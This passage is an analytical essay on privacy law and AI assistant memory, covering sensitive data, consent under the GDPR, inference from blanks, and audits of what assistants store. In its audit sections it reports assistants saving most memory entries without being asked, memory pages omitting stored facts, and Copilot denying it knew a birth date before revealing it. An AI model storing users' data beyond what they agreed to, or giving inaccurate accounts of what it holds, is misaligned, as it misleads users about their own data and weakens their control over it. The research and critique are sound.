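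Ohm also answers Solove's argument from inference. The concept of personal data, which Solove has spent years refining, expands in the same way, because better analysis lets companies identify people from more and more data. Ohm argues that if this is no reason to give up the concept of personal data, it is no reason to give up the concept of sensitive data either. Laws could treat a recorded diagnosis as sensitive in itself, and treat other data as sensitive when they reveal a diagnosis in combination. A theoretical possibility of inference should not be enough. Regulators could publish lists of the inferences that have become practical, so that small firms would not have to follow the research.

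This answer counters the claim that lists of sensitive data are incoherent, but until the CJEU sets a threshold, companies must draw the line themselves. Lists can also catch harmless uses. Ohm himself gives the somewhat trivial example of the Illinois law, which can affect apps that turn faces into cartoons without identifying anyone.

### Harm as a reason and harm as proof

Supporters of Solove's approach need not require victims to prove harm. Legislators can use harm to decide which practices to restrict without making enforcement depend on proof that anyone was hurt, as they do with speed limits. In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2021) argue that courts should often not require proof of harm because it is irrelevant to the lawsuit's purpose. A rule against carrying family information into work emails restricts a use, and an authority could check for breaches by testing the assistant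 with invented users.

The more serious difficulty is that laws built on a harm test have to settle who assesses the risk. Ohm warns that when a law leaves details to be worked out later, agencies defer to companies, which end up governing themselves. A company that profits from personalisation has an interest in finding its own uses low-risk. Wachter and Mittelstadt share part of this concern and say that companies should not judge alone whether an inference is proportionate.

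Ohm supports laws on particular uses as well as laws on particular kinds of data. For AI assistants, rules on use probably matter more. Lists of sensitive data work best when a company can choose not to collect something, as an employer can leave religion off a form. An assistant's maker cannot stop Dana from typing about her brother, and once she has, most of what can go wrong depends on where the message goes next.

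### Sensitive data for detecting bias

Under one rule in the EU's AI Act, whether a company may use sensitive data depends on the purpose. A company can't check whether its system treats blind or Jewish people worse without knowing which people in its test data are blind or Jewish. The 2024 Act therefore allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

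The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the task. The provider must limit reuse, control and document access, and prevent other parties from obtaining the data. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the permission to providers of other AI systems and models and to organisations that use them. The Commission had also proposed replacing strict necessity with ordinary necessity, but Parliament and the Council kept the stricter test. The extension matters for general assistants because they are usually not high-risk systems under the Act.

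If it met strict conditions, a company could now use the fact that a user is Jewish to check whether its assistant answers Jewish users less accurately. Saving the same fact to suggest menus would still require explicit consent. The rules therefore differ by purpose, as Solove would want. But the permission to check for bias is an exception to Article 9, and the company needs it only because that article lists religion among the kinds of data it protects. The conditions are strict because even checking for bias may tempt a company to infer the religion of users who never stated it.

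### Separate stores and a record of origin

A memory built on these ideas would control which entries each task can use. Ohm expects that rules on sensitive information might lead a company to split a database in two, with stricter limits on access to the sensitive half. That splits the data by kind, but the system would need to divide it by purpose to stop the email about Dana's brother.

In the notation introduced earlier, S is everything the system retains and C is the working state it assembles for a request. Suppose each entry m carries a set of permitted purposes P(m), and the system assigns each request a purpose p. It may then build C only from entries for which p belongs to P(m). For Dana, the entries might look like this:

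| Entry | Origin | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Describe images in words | Her custom instructions | Any answer to Dana herself |
| Keeps Friday evenings free | Request to plan her week | Scheduling |
| Wants kosher caterers | Party planning | Food and events |
| Has a brother who drinks | Late conversation asking for advice | Family advice |
| Observes the Sabbath | Inferred from two entries above | None until Dana confirms it |

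When Dana asks for an email to her manager, the purpose is work correspondence, so the entry about her brother never reaches the model and cannot leak into the draft, however the model interprets the request. Telling the model to be discreet is weaker protection, because it leaves the entry in the model's input and relies on the model to ignore it.

Keeping the stores separate also limits what the system can infer. Neither the free Friday evenings nor the caterers alone makes it likely that Dana observes the Sabbath, and if no task can read both stores, the system can't combine the two clues. Planning a Friday dinner would require both stores, so the system would have to open them for that task and avoid saving what it concluded.

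The weak point is the label p. A request such as "Write to my manager about next week" involves both work and scheduling, and if the system opens every store that might help, the stores are no longer separate. If it opens too few, Dana may have to repeat herself. She might also want to mention her brother when she applies for carer's leave. The assistant could ask before crossing from one store to another, which would take a few seconds and leave the decision with her, though her brother would still have no say. Dividing memory by topic, as Claude's topic files do, is a step in this direction, but a file about family protects him only if the system also limits which requests can open it.

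The entry "Has a brother who drinks" preserves the subject and the type of information, while the record of origin adds who said it, to whom and on what condition. Without those details, nobody can apply Nissenbaum's test to a later use. Wachter and Mittelstadt would also require a company to explain to Dana why it had acceptable grounds for an inference, which it could not do if it no longer knew which messages the inference came from.

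A record of where each entry came from also makes deletion work properly. If Dana removes the line about caterers, the system can find every entry that depended on it, such as "observes the Sabbath", and delete or recalculate those entries. A background process that keeps rewriting one broad summary loses this record unless it stores which conversations each sentence came from. Guesses that a model makes during a conversation and never writes down have no such record, and separate stores can only reduce the information it can guess from.

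## The view that users should decide what a profile holds

Even if an assistant sorts its memory by purpose, someone must decide what goes into it. Defenders of user choice say the person the profile describes should decide. Dana could choose whether the assistant remembers her screen reader, her religion or her worries about her brother. The company would have to ask her clearly and follow her choices.

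### Repeating the same request every day

The best argument for this view concerns disability. If an assistant refuses to store anything that touches on health, Dana has to ask for image descriptions in every new conversation. If she does so 15 times a day and each request takes ten seconds, she spends about 15 hours a year asking, and the company still receives the same fact about her each time. A sighted user who likes short answers has to say so only once, so a rule meant to protect disabled people would give them a worse product.

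Cautious defaults cause a milder version of the same problem. Claude leaves health out of its memory files until the user turns the topic on, so the people who most need the feature have to find a setting that everyone else can ignore.

People also know things about their own lives that no list or classifier can take into account. A teacher who writes a public blog about her diabetes loses little if an assistant remembers it. A colleague who has hidden the same illness from the head teacher could lose a promotion. Article 9 treats their data alike. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review by the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, criticises the focus on personal choice for treating people as isolated individuals, but grants that such choice "accommodates our diverse notions of privacy and preferences for disclosure".

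### What explicit consent requires

The GDPR provides for user choice through explicit consent, the Article 9 exception that best fits a consumer assistant. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains the standard in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), and the table shows how it applies to a single memory entry.

| Requirement | What the company must do | Dana's screen reader |
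|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Let her refuse without a penalty | The assistant still answers her if she says no |
| Specific | Ask separately for each purpose | One question covers image descriptions, another covers advertising |
| Informed | Tell her beforehand who will use which data and why, and that she can withdraw | A short notice stands above the buttons |
| Express | Obtain a statement of agreement | She presses "Yes, save this" |
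| Easy to withdraw | Make stopping as easy as starting | She presses "Forget this" in the same place |

The company also has to be able to prove that she agreed, for example by keeping a record of the screen she saw.

In an EDPB example close to Dana's case, an airline asks a passenger who needs help boarding for her explicit consent to use information about her health. She cannot get the help without giving the information, but the EDPB accepts her consent because the airline needs the data for the service she requested and she could still fly without assistance. By the same reasoning, an AI company may tell Dana that it can describe images automatically only if it remembers her request. It may not also make her agree to something unrelated. The EDPB rejects the consent collected by a photo-editing app that works only if users accept location tracking and targeted advertising.

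Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A ticket agent breaks this rule, for example, if it obtains consent to marketing with one click but makes customers phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw it. Once a user withdraws consent, the company must stop the processing and delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. An assistant's delete button may not remove every copy of the data.

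Neither a contract nor legitimate interests is an Article 9 exception, so even if Dana paid for an assistant that promises to remember her disability, the company would still have to ask for her consent. Accepting the terms of service does not count as consent. The EDPB's 2019 guidelines on contracts for online services call accepting terms and giving consent "entirely different concepts".

A contract can justify personalisation with ordinary data, but only if users expect it as an intrinsic part of the service. The EDPB gives the example of a hotel search site that profiles its users' past spending to recommend hotels. The site could find hotels without the profile, so the contract does not justify the profiling. A company that advertises its assistant as one that remembers you has a better argument for storing Dana's home town, but that argument does not extend to her religion, which is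 not ordinary data.

### Default-on memory and details mentioned in passing

A memory switch that is on by default does not meet the standard for consent. The CJEU held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. In May 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied that decision to cookies that build advertising profiles and held that opt-out consent had no effect, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows*. Default-on memory may still be lawful for ordinary data under another legal basis, but a company would need a separate step for special category data.

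A user who turns the switch on herself has taken an active step, but she has agreed only to what the screen described. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a summary for organisations, says that a purpose such as "improving user experience" is too vague. It accepts the wording "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data" but not "It is clear to me that my data will be processed". A banner that tells users the assistant may remember sensitive details, with an OK button below it, resembles the rejected version. OpenAI's advice to check the settings or use a temporary chat has a similar weakness if a company relies on it alone, because users who object have to act to protect themselves.

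If Dana writes "I use a screen reader, so describe this chart", she is explaining how she wants the chart described. She has not said whether the company may still use that detail next month. The EDPB requires new, specific consent when a company adds a purpose, and it does not accept continued use of a service as consent.

"Remember that I use a screen reader" comes much closer, because Dana has named the information and asked the company to keep it. She may still not know which tasks will use the entry or how to withdraw consent. The assistant could address this with a short card that reads, "Save 'describe images in words' for all chats? Yes or No." The EDPB recommends something similar for medical records, where a person first replies "I agree" to an email and then confirms through a link or code.

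Inferred attributes are harder to handle, because a company must have consent before it processes the data. If an assistant works out that Dana observes the Sabbath and then asks whether it may save this, it has already processed data about her religion. It can avoid most of the problem by asking about the task instead, for example "Should I keep Friday evenings free from now on?" Dana gets the same help and can answer without explaining why.

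### What eighteen users believed about memory

Consent also has to be informed, and many users do not know what AI memory does. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China aged 19 to 27. The interviews, held online in Chinese, centred on ChatGPT's memory. They covered how participants thought memory worked, what they would share, and what control they wanted when a system creates, stores, uses and updates a memory. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes and agreed closely on the fifth of the data that both labelled (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

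Some participants thought that memory lasted for only one conversation. Others thought that their chats went into the model's training data. A group with more technical experience described something like a summary of useful points, which is nearer the truth. Many, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, said they did not know how memory worked. Another participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

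A user who believes the assistant forgets everything when she closes the window may type things she would never agree to store. If she then clicks "yes" to a memory feature, her agreement is based on a mistake. A better notice might correct it, but only if she reads it.

The interviews also support the claim that people judge their own risks differently. Participants wanted to keep bank details, a permanent home address, unpublished research and political views out of the assistant's memory. Of these, only political views are on the GDPR's list of special categories. Participants were glad to have the assistant remember coding formats or the background to a long assignment, because this saved them from repeating themselves. One liked the idea of an assistant that felt like someone who knew them.

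Participants also worried about what the assistant might infer about them. One compared the experience to "running naked". Others wanted the assistant to tell them what it had inferred and how confident it was, and to let them delete those inferences.

Eighteen interviews can show that these misunderstandings exist but not how common they are. The participants were young and mostly well educated, so the general public may understand memory less well. Zhang and colleagues expect users in Western countries to be more cautious, but they did not test this. They also did not report whether any participant was disabled or religious, so the study offers little evidence on whether people in Dana's position would accept the trade.

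### Approving each entry

Based on these interviews, Zhang and colleagues propose that new memories stay pending until the user approves, edits or rejects them. The assistant would treat its inferences as guesses for the user to confirm. Each entry would show where it came from, and conversations would start without memory unless the user opened one of several separate workspaces. Dana could keep one workspace for planning her week and another for family matters.

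Critics answer that people stop reading questions they see too often, a problem the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls click fatigue. If an assistant proposes four profile entries a day, a user faces almost 1,500 decisions a year. Zhang and colleagues concede that more control brings more mental effort and fatigue. The EDPB warns that click fatigue threatens people most where the processing would be unlawful without their consent, but it leaves companies to find a solution.

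A weekly list would reduce the interruptions. The assistant could collect its proposals, show them together, and discard any the user had not approved after a few days, so ignoring the list would count as a refusal. Companies might hesitate to build this because they would keep less information. The list also works better for separate notes than for a single summary like the one ChatGPT now rewrites in the background, although a system could show which sentences of a summary had changed.

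Some participants would not accept even this. One wanted the assistant to have no memory and to treat every task as independent of the last. An off switch suits that person, provided the assistant works normally without memory.

### Fields that fill themselves

Optional disclosure lets users give a personal detail or leave it blank. On a paper form, a blank normally leaves the organisation without the information, but an AI assistant has other sources. If a user skips a question about religion and asks for kosher caterers the next day, a background process can use that request to fill in the blank.

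Sampson and Bogen distinguish personalisation that the user starts from personalisation that the platform starts, and note that one product can combine them. A user might type a few facts about herself while the company keeps adjusting her experience based on preferences it has inferred. She controls what she types, but much of her profile comes from elsewhere. In the donated records, ChatGPT wrote most of the notes without being asked.

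The obvious remedy is to treat a blank as an instruction, so that if Dana declined to state her religion, the system would save no inference about it either. One interview participant wanted a similar command to make the assistant "shut up" about chosen topics.

This kind of block has two weaknesses. The software has to recognise a religious inference to discard it, and it cannot stop the model from making a passing guess while writing an answer. The record that Dana declined is also a clue about her. A company can remove that clue by blocking sensitive inferences for everyone until they opt in, so that people who declined look the same as people who never saw the question.

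### What a blank reveals

Skipping a question can still reveal something about a user. Suppose that 10 per cent of an assistant's users have a certain disability, and a sign-up form asks about it but lets them skip the question. Everyone who answers tells the truth, but only 40 per cent of users with the disability answer, compared with 80 per cent of those without it. A user who skips the question then has a 25 per cent chance of having the disability.

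Out of 1,000 users, 100 have the disability, and 60 of them leave the field blank. Of the other 900, 180 leave it blank. Disabled users therefore account for 60 of the 240 blanks, so a blank raises the company's estimate of the chance that a user has the disability from 10 per cent to 25 per cent.

In general, let p be the share of users with the trait, a the share of them who say so, and b the share of the others who say they lack it. Then:

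P(trait | blank) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

With the figures above, this is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25 per cent. The result depends heavily on b, which the 60 silent users cannot influence:

| Share of other users who answer "no" | Blanks from users with the trait | Blanks from other users | Chance that a blank means the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 900 | 6% |
| 40% | 60 | 540 | 10% |
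| 80% | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 100% |

The company learns nothing about the trait from a blank only when people with and without it skip the question equally often, as in the 40 per cent row. The top row describes a form where users can't answer "no", such as an open box for anything the assistant should take into account. A blank on that form slightly lowers the probability that the user has the trait. For image descriptions, this design works almost as well as one with a "no" option, since the assistant only needs to know which users want them.

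A "prefer not to say" button can make a disability easier to infer. If 30 of 60 users with the disability press it and only 20 of 180 users without it do, 60 per cent of those who press it have the disability.

Companies can also combine a blank field with other clues. In the case above, the blank multiplies the odds of the trait by three. If a blank religion field had the same effect for Dana, the earlier estimate that she observes the Sabbath would rise from 75 to about 90 per cent, if the clues are independent. The CJEU has set no threshold of probability, so a blank could itself count as special category data.

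### Why silence becomes harder to keep

The lower rows of the table show a process that economists call unravelling. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains it with a crate of oranges. A buyer knows that a crate holds at most 100 oranges but can't open it before paying. A seller with 100 will say so, because the buyer would take silence to mean fewer. Buyers can then assume that any seller who stays silent has at most 99, so the seller with 99 speaks too, and so on down to the seller with one orange. Each seller is free to say nothing, but buyers would assume that a silent seller had the fewest oranges.

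Peppet, an American law professor, applied this to personal data. A careful driver accepts a monitor in the car in return for up to 25 per cent off the insurance premium. As more careful drivers do the same, the insurer can start to assume that those who refuse drive badly.

The process works only when information is easy to share and possible to check, and when listeners draw conclusions from silence. An ordinary assistant meets few of these conditions. Nobody checks whether a user has a disability, and a user without one gains little by saying so. A figure as high as 80 per cent is therefore more plausible for an insurance or job application form. An assistant could become more like such a form if it kept urging users to complete their profiles for better answers.

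Social norms can also slow the spread of disclosure. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to American colleges that had made submitting SAT scores optional. The theory predicts that almost everyone should submit, but women and African-American applicants more often withheld scores, even reasonable ones. The researchers suggested that these groups had come to regard the test as unfair. If many users without a disability left the disability field blank on principle, they would protect users who had a reason to leave it blank.

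Peppet doubts that norms will protect economically valuable information, so he looks to law. Rules against asking have little effect, because people with favourable answers volunteer them. US law forbids employers to ask applicants about disabilities, but a healthy applicant can still mention her health. Rules against telling would be worse for Dana, who needs to tell the assistant about her screen reader. Peppet prefers rules against use, such as the 2008 US law that bars health insurers from using genetic information. For an assistant, such a rule would forbid the company to draw any conclusion from what a user leaves blank.

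Peppet criticises privacy scholars for relying on individual control, but the European standard of consent goes some way towards limiting how data may be used. The EDPB says that consent is not free if refusing it has significant negative consequences, such as substantial extra costs, and that employees can seldom consent freely to their employer's requests. An insurer that charged people much more for keeping their health data private could therefore not rely on the consent of those who shared it to avoid the higher price. That protection depends on somebody noticing the price difference and complaining.

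### What other people disclose

One user's silence does not oblige anyone else to keep quiet. In *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), Barocas and Levy identify three ways in which one person's privacy depends on others: through social ties, similarity and difference.

Social ties are the simplest case. If Dana's brother uses the same assistant and asks what present to buy a sister who uses a screen reader, he tells the company something she may have chosen to leave out of her own profile. The company can reduce this harm, with very little loss to him, by saving "prefers accessible gifts" without mentioning his sister.

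A company can infer a user's disability from that user's similarity to strangers. In the invented case, the 40 disabled users who answered the question give the company examples of how disabled users write and what they ask for. The company can then use a model to look for the same patterns among the 60 who did not answer. Each of the 40 agreed to disclose only their own disability. Separate consent for this further use would help, but no individual among the 60 could stop it by refusing.

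When most people disclose information about themselves, they can expose someone who differs from them or refuses to disclose. Natalie Ram's 2022 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes three ways this can happen. An observer can identify someone by elimination, notice that someone's data look unusual, or hold a refusal against the person who refuses. For example, if three flatmates share a shopping account that orders kosher food, and two of them tell the assistant that they eat anything, the assistant can infer that the third may keep kosher.

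Ram writes that Barocas and Levy reject asking users to weigh other people's interests, since people can scarcely look after their own. For dependencies that arise from difference, they would restrict mass collection from the start. For assistants, this would mean not asking every user about disability and not training a system to predict it across all users.

Defenders of user choice can accept those limits and keep most of their case. Dana's decision to add her screen reader works even if millions of others say nothing, because she wants the company to know. Her decision to leave out her religion works only if the company and other people cooperate. User choice is therefore a good reason to store what people ask an assistant to remember, but it does little to protect what they withhold.

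### Profiles that users hold themselves

Some of the company's power over a profile comes from storing it. Dana could instead keep the file on her own phone, or with a service she has chosen, and share entries from it with whichever assistant she is using. Custom instructions are a basic version of this, since she can copy the text from one product and paste it into another. With her own file, she could see every entry, take the file to a competitor, and withdraw an entry by no longer sending it.

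Peppet explores a more ambitious form that he calls the personal prospectus. It would gather a person's verified records, from bank accounts to health monitors, into one digital résumé that she could share with a click. He compares it with the files that companies compile from scattered data, which reduce a person to categories, often contain errors and are hard to inspect. A person who presents her own records can at least see what they contain and know that they describe her.

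He also warns that people who hold the keys to their own data "can be asked—or forced—to unlock the door". He describes a company that was installing iris scanners across León, Mexico, starting with compulsory scans for convicted criminals. One of its executives predicted that everyone would eventually join, because opting out "puts more of a flag on you". A landlord or employer could create the same pressure by asking every applicant to share a portable assistant profile.

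Profiles can be designed to make such demands less rewarding. An insurer values a prospectus because someone has verified its contents, and unravelling depends on that verification. Dana's assistant can describe a picture for her without proof that she uses a screen reader. Her file could therefore hold unsigned statements that she can change at any time. These would be enough for the assistant, but a suspicious landlord could learn very little from them.

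The company would still process health data whenever Dana sent it a revealing line, so it would need her explicit consent. A button that releases one line to one assistant for one task would come closer to the legal standard than a general memory switch, as long as the notice beside it was clear and nobody pressured her to use it.

Even if the file moved to Dana's phone, however, the company's servers would still hold her chats unless she deleted them or the company agreed not to keep them. A background process could build a second profile from those chats. The assistant would then use that profile, and Dana would control only the one she wrote herself.

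## What assistants store, show and delete

Dana can only make decisions about entries she can find. In 2026, three research groups measured what assistants store about their users. One group also compared this with what users can see and checked what was left after a user had deleted everything.

### How the three audits worked

Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT records of 80 regular users, who obtained their files through the GDPR right to a copy of one's data and donated them. About a third of the users lived in the United States and nearly all the rest in Europe. The researchers counted an entry as stored if the file showed ChatGPT sending it to the "bio" tool. They found 2,050 such entries, from 65 of the 80 users.

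Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used the same kind of record to study what ChatGPT remembers about health. Their participants lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They argue that many people in these countries turn to a free chatbot because doctors are scarce or expensive. They analysed 179,057 conversations by 1,057 people, collected in February 2026. Of these people, 766 had memory entries, which the researchers grouped by conversation into 7,051 logs. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* appears to use the same donated data and counts 12,112 separate entries, also from 766 users.

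Exported files contain only what the company puts in them. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, therefore tested assistants by posing as two invented users. They gave each user 83 facts, including a religion, a disability and a blood type, and chose unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess. They ran the tests in June and July 2026 on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. In the ordinary version of the test, the user mentioned the facts while getting help with a task and never asked the assistant to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chats and counted a fact as stored if it appeared on the assistant's memory page or in its reply to a question.

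| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque | Jarin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Donated ChatGPT files | Donated ChatGPT files | Two invented users on five assistants |
| Meaning of "stored" | An entry sent to the "bio" tool | The same, grouped by conversation | A fact shown on the memory page or given in an answer |
| Meaning of "sensitive" | Data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR | Seven kinds of health information, with a risk score from 1 to 5 | Facts chosen in advance, such as illnesses and painful life events |
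| Model that labelled the data | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 |
| Model's agreement with people | 74% | 94% | 99% |

The percentages in the last row depend on how hard each task was as well as how good the model was. GPT-4.1 only had to compare each answer with a fact the researchers already knew. GPT-4o had to apply legal definitions to short notes, and the two people who checked its work agreed with each other on only 88 of 100 entries. Zaman and Hoque's two reviewers judged whether 200 of the model's labels were right, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the cases from scratch.

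### Entries that nobody asked for

Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had written 96 per cent of the entries in the files they studied without being asked, and Zaman and Hoque found 95 per cent in theirs. Both teams looked for requests by searching the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember" or "note that". Dash and colleagues list English phrases, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so they may have missed some requests. Zaman and Hoque also searched for Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases and allowed for misspellings, with almost the same result. Garimella had GPT-5 label the entries instead, and found signs of a request in 0.6 per cent.

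These findings fit poorly with some of OpenAI's descriptions. Its page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI also says the older system relied on "strong cues", but ChatGPT did not need them. The main help page is more accurate because it adds that ChatGPT may also save details it finds useful.

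An entry that the user didn't request can still accurately reflect what they said. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each entry with the user's messages and earlier entries. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to when rating them.

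The paper's headline figure, that 84 per cent of memories are directly grounded in what users said, is weaker evidence because it is based on how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's messages and earlier entries. A false entry that Dana drinks could count as grounded because it shares a key word with her question about her brother's drinking.

### How much of it is sensitive

Dash and colleagues found special category data, most often about health, in 7 per cent of entries. They report that 54 per cent of participants had at least one such entry. This percentage must refer to the 65 people with any entries, because they also report personal data for 91 per cent of participants, which would be about 73 of the 80 people who took part. About 35 people therefore had special category data in memory, or 44 per cent of all participants.

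The 7 per cent, roughly 140 entries, is uncertain because it is small. If GPT-4o had wrongly flagged just 3 per cent of the ordinary entries, nearly 60 of the 140 would be mistakes. It may also have missed some entries it should have flagged. The researchers gave it the GDPR's own definitions, so it is unclear how it treated a proxy such as a request for kosher caterers, which the CJEU's judgments would probably cover.

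The researchers also classed 52 per cent of entries as psychological, but most of these did not concern moods. They sorted them using seven categories from research on how people understand other minds. Desires, which included preferences and goals, appeared in 73 per cent of the psychological entries, and emotions in 14 per cent. So about 7 per cent of all entries recorded a feeling, such as one that described a user as lonely at times despite having friends and family. The labels here are more reliable, since people and the model agreed on 93 per cent of them.

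Zaman and Hoque, using a broad definition, found health information in 21 per cent of conversations and 41 per cent of memory logs. They instructed the model to assume that a symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. They also counted a person's age, gender or job if it gave context to a medical question, and such details made up 62 per cent of the health logs.

The model's risk scores do not match its health labels. It gave 5,760 of the 7,051 logs a score of 1, which the instructions reserve for logs without personal health data. Only 4,152 logs had no health label, so at least 1,608 logs with a health label also scored 1. The share of logs with health information is 18 per cent based on the scores and 41 per cent based on the labels.

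Garimella used a different classification for memories that seem to come from the same people. About 65 per cent of the entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Only 84 entries, or 0.7 per cent, fell into his "highly sensitive" group, which included mental-health crises, addiction, trauma and immigration status. Some listed a person's medicines and doses. He does not report checking the results against human labels and warns that they may not be fully correct. Depending on the definition, 0.7 to 41 per cent of the memories ChatGPT stored about these donors could count as sensitive.

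Garimella also found 703 entries that identified someone other than the user, spread across 205 of the 766 users. They included children's names and ages, a spouse's employer and the behaviour of former partners.

### Whether ChatGPT avoided sensitive facts

At launch, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive facts unless users asked it to. OpenAI's Joanne Jang also said the feature was designed to refuse to save passwords or passport numbers, according to Fortune (2024). Garimella found two entries that contained complete login details, including one with the username and password for a student's database.

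Two failures among 12,112 entries don't show that the safeguard was useless, since nobody knows how many passwords ChatGPT declined to save. Zaman and Hoque's figures allow a rough test for health. About 4 per cent of all conversations left something in memory, and conversations about health should have done so less often if ChatGPT was limiting what it saved on sensitive subjects.

Roughly 3,100 conversations were mainly about what the researchers call stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness, HIV or drug use. Memory held 135 logs from these conversations, also about 4 per cent. Conversations about symptoms seem to have produced logs less often, with 125 logs for some 6,100 conversations, or 2 per cent. The comparison is crude because the model gave each conversation a single label, and a log saved from a conversation about symptoms might mention only the user's age. Still, the figures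 are no evidence that ChatGPT was especially careful with stigmatised conditions.

OpenAI's main help page now says that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. Its page about the yearly recap feature still carries the older statement that ChatGPT "is trained not to proactively remember sensitive information" unless asked. Both can be true, because training can make such entries less likely without preventing them. But a user who reads only the recap page would expect more protection than the audits found.

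### From a passing symptom to a lasting trait

Zaman and Hoque's most serious charge is that ChatGPT turns a symptom someone mentions once into a permanent feature of that person. One of their examples is an entry that reads "User experiences a persistent dry cough" and also mentions an evening fever. The entry is in the present tense and has no end date, so ChatGPT would still be reading it a year later, even if the cough had cleared up in a fortnight. They see this as a breach of contextual integrity, because the user described the cough to get advice that day.

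The examples make it plausible that entries record temporary problems as lasting ones, but the study did not measure how often this happens. That would have required comparing each entry with the original message. The printed examples are not exact quotations, because a model replaced identifying details with invented ones.

Some of the study's results are evidence against the stronger claim that ChatGPT's memory favours diagnoses. Symptoms were the main subject of 16 per cent of the health conversations but only 4 per cent of the health logs in memory. High and extreme risk scores were equally common in both, at about 3.6 per cent. The share of background facts such as age and occupation was higher in the logs, at 62 per cent compared with about 40 per cent in the conversations.

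Dreaming might reduce the problem of outdated notes, since it revises them as events pass. It could change "has a cough" to "had a cough in March", for example. The new note would be more accurate, but a series of them would amount to a medical history with dates.

### Why the donated files say little about the current system

Both sets of files describe the older list of saved memories, which ChatGPT has largely replaced with a summary built from all of a user's chats. In Dash and colleagues' data, fewer than one message in ten led to an entry in the older list. They also trained and prompted smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them on the other messages as well. Personal data of the kind they had counted appeared in 32 to 35 per cent of the imitated entries, compared with 28 per cent of the real ones. A system that draws on every message may therefore store somewhat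 more personal data, although the imitations are only limited evidence of what ChatGPT itself would write.

Researchers may not be able to repeat the audits on the new system. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, as far as they could tell, the file users download no longer contained memory entries. Users can still switch back to the older list where OpenAI offers the choice. To examine the summary, outsiders have to question the assistant, as Jarin and colleagues did.

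### What five assistants kept about the same two people

The table shows results from the ordinary version of the *FORGETMENOT* test as shares of the 83 facts. "Found by any method" counts facts that appeared on the memory page or in answers to general or specific questions. The 59 per cent for Replika is inferred from the paper's averages.

| Assistant | Found by any method | On the memory page | Given when asked about each fact |
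|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 71% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 48% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 25% |

ChatGPT kept the most facts, including 91 per cent of the health facts and all the painful life events. Replika, a companion app, also kept many highly sensitive facts. Claude kept the fewest overall but stored all the financial facts, which are not special category data.

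Users could also give an assistant the facts by pasting in text, such as an old email. When the text included words like "remember", most of the assistants stored more than they had from ordinary conversation. Copilot's share rose most, to 65 per cent, and Claude's rose to 47 per cent. Replika stored less. A person who pastes in an email to have it shortened probably isn't asking the assistant to remember its contents.

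These figures probably overstate what a typical user would leave behind. The invented users disclosed dozens of private facts in a few conversations, and the researchers counted a fact as stored if it surfaced even once. Two users are also too few to show how an assistant treats different kinds of people, or whether it would save an illness for one person after ignoring it in another. The results from free accounts may not apply to paid ones, which often have fuller memory. The ranking of the assistants is more useful than the exact percentages, but it dates from one summer when at least one company was changing its system.

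### What the memory page leaves out

Jarin and colleagues found that memory pages listed an average of 21 per cent of the facts, while specific questions brought out 42 per cent. A user who checked the page would have seen about half of what the assistant could tell her. The researchers conclude that the pages reveal about 20 per cent less than the assistants store, but that figure is a difference in percentage points.

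The Copilot and Gemini pages showed none of the facts in the ordinary test. Claude's page listed as many facts as specific questions revealed, but the two lists differed, since all the methods together found 31 per cent of the facts.

Asking an assistant what it remembers, which OpenAI suggests as a check, was not much better. ChatGPT gave 31 per cent of the facts in answer to a general question, and 71 per cent when the researchers asked about each fact in turn. For Claude the figures were 6 and 25 per cent. To find out that the assistant has information about her brother, Dana would have to suspect it already and ask about him specifically. Even then, a denial may be false, as when Copilot said it did not know a user's birth date and then gave the date when the request was worded differently.

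OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the memory summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it does not list. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a wrong assumption by the system is harder to spot than a wrong fact the user stated.

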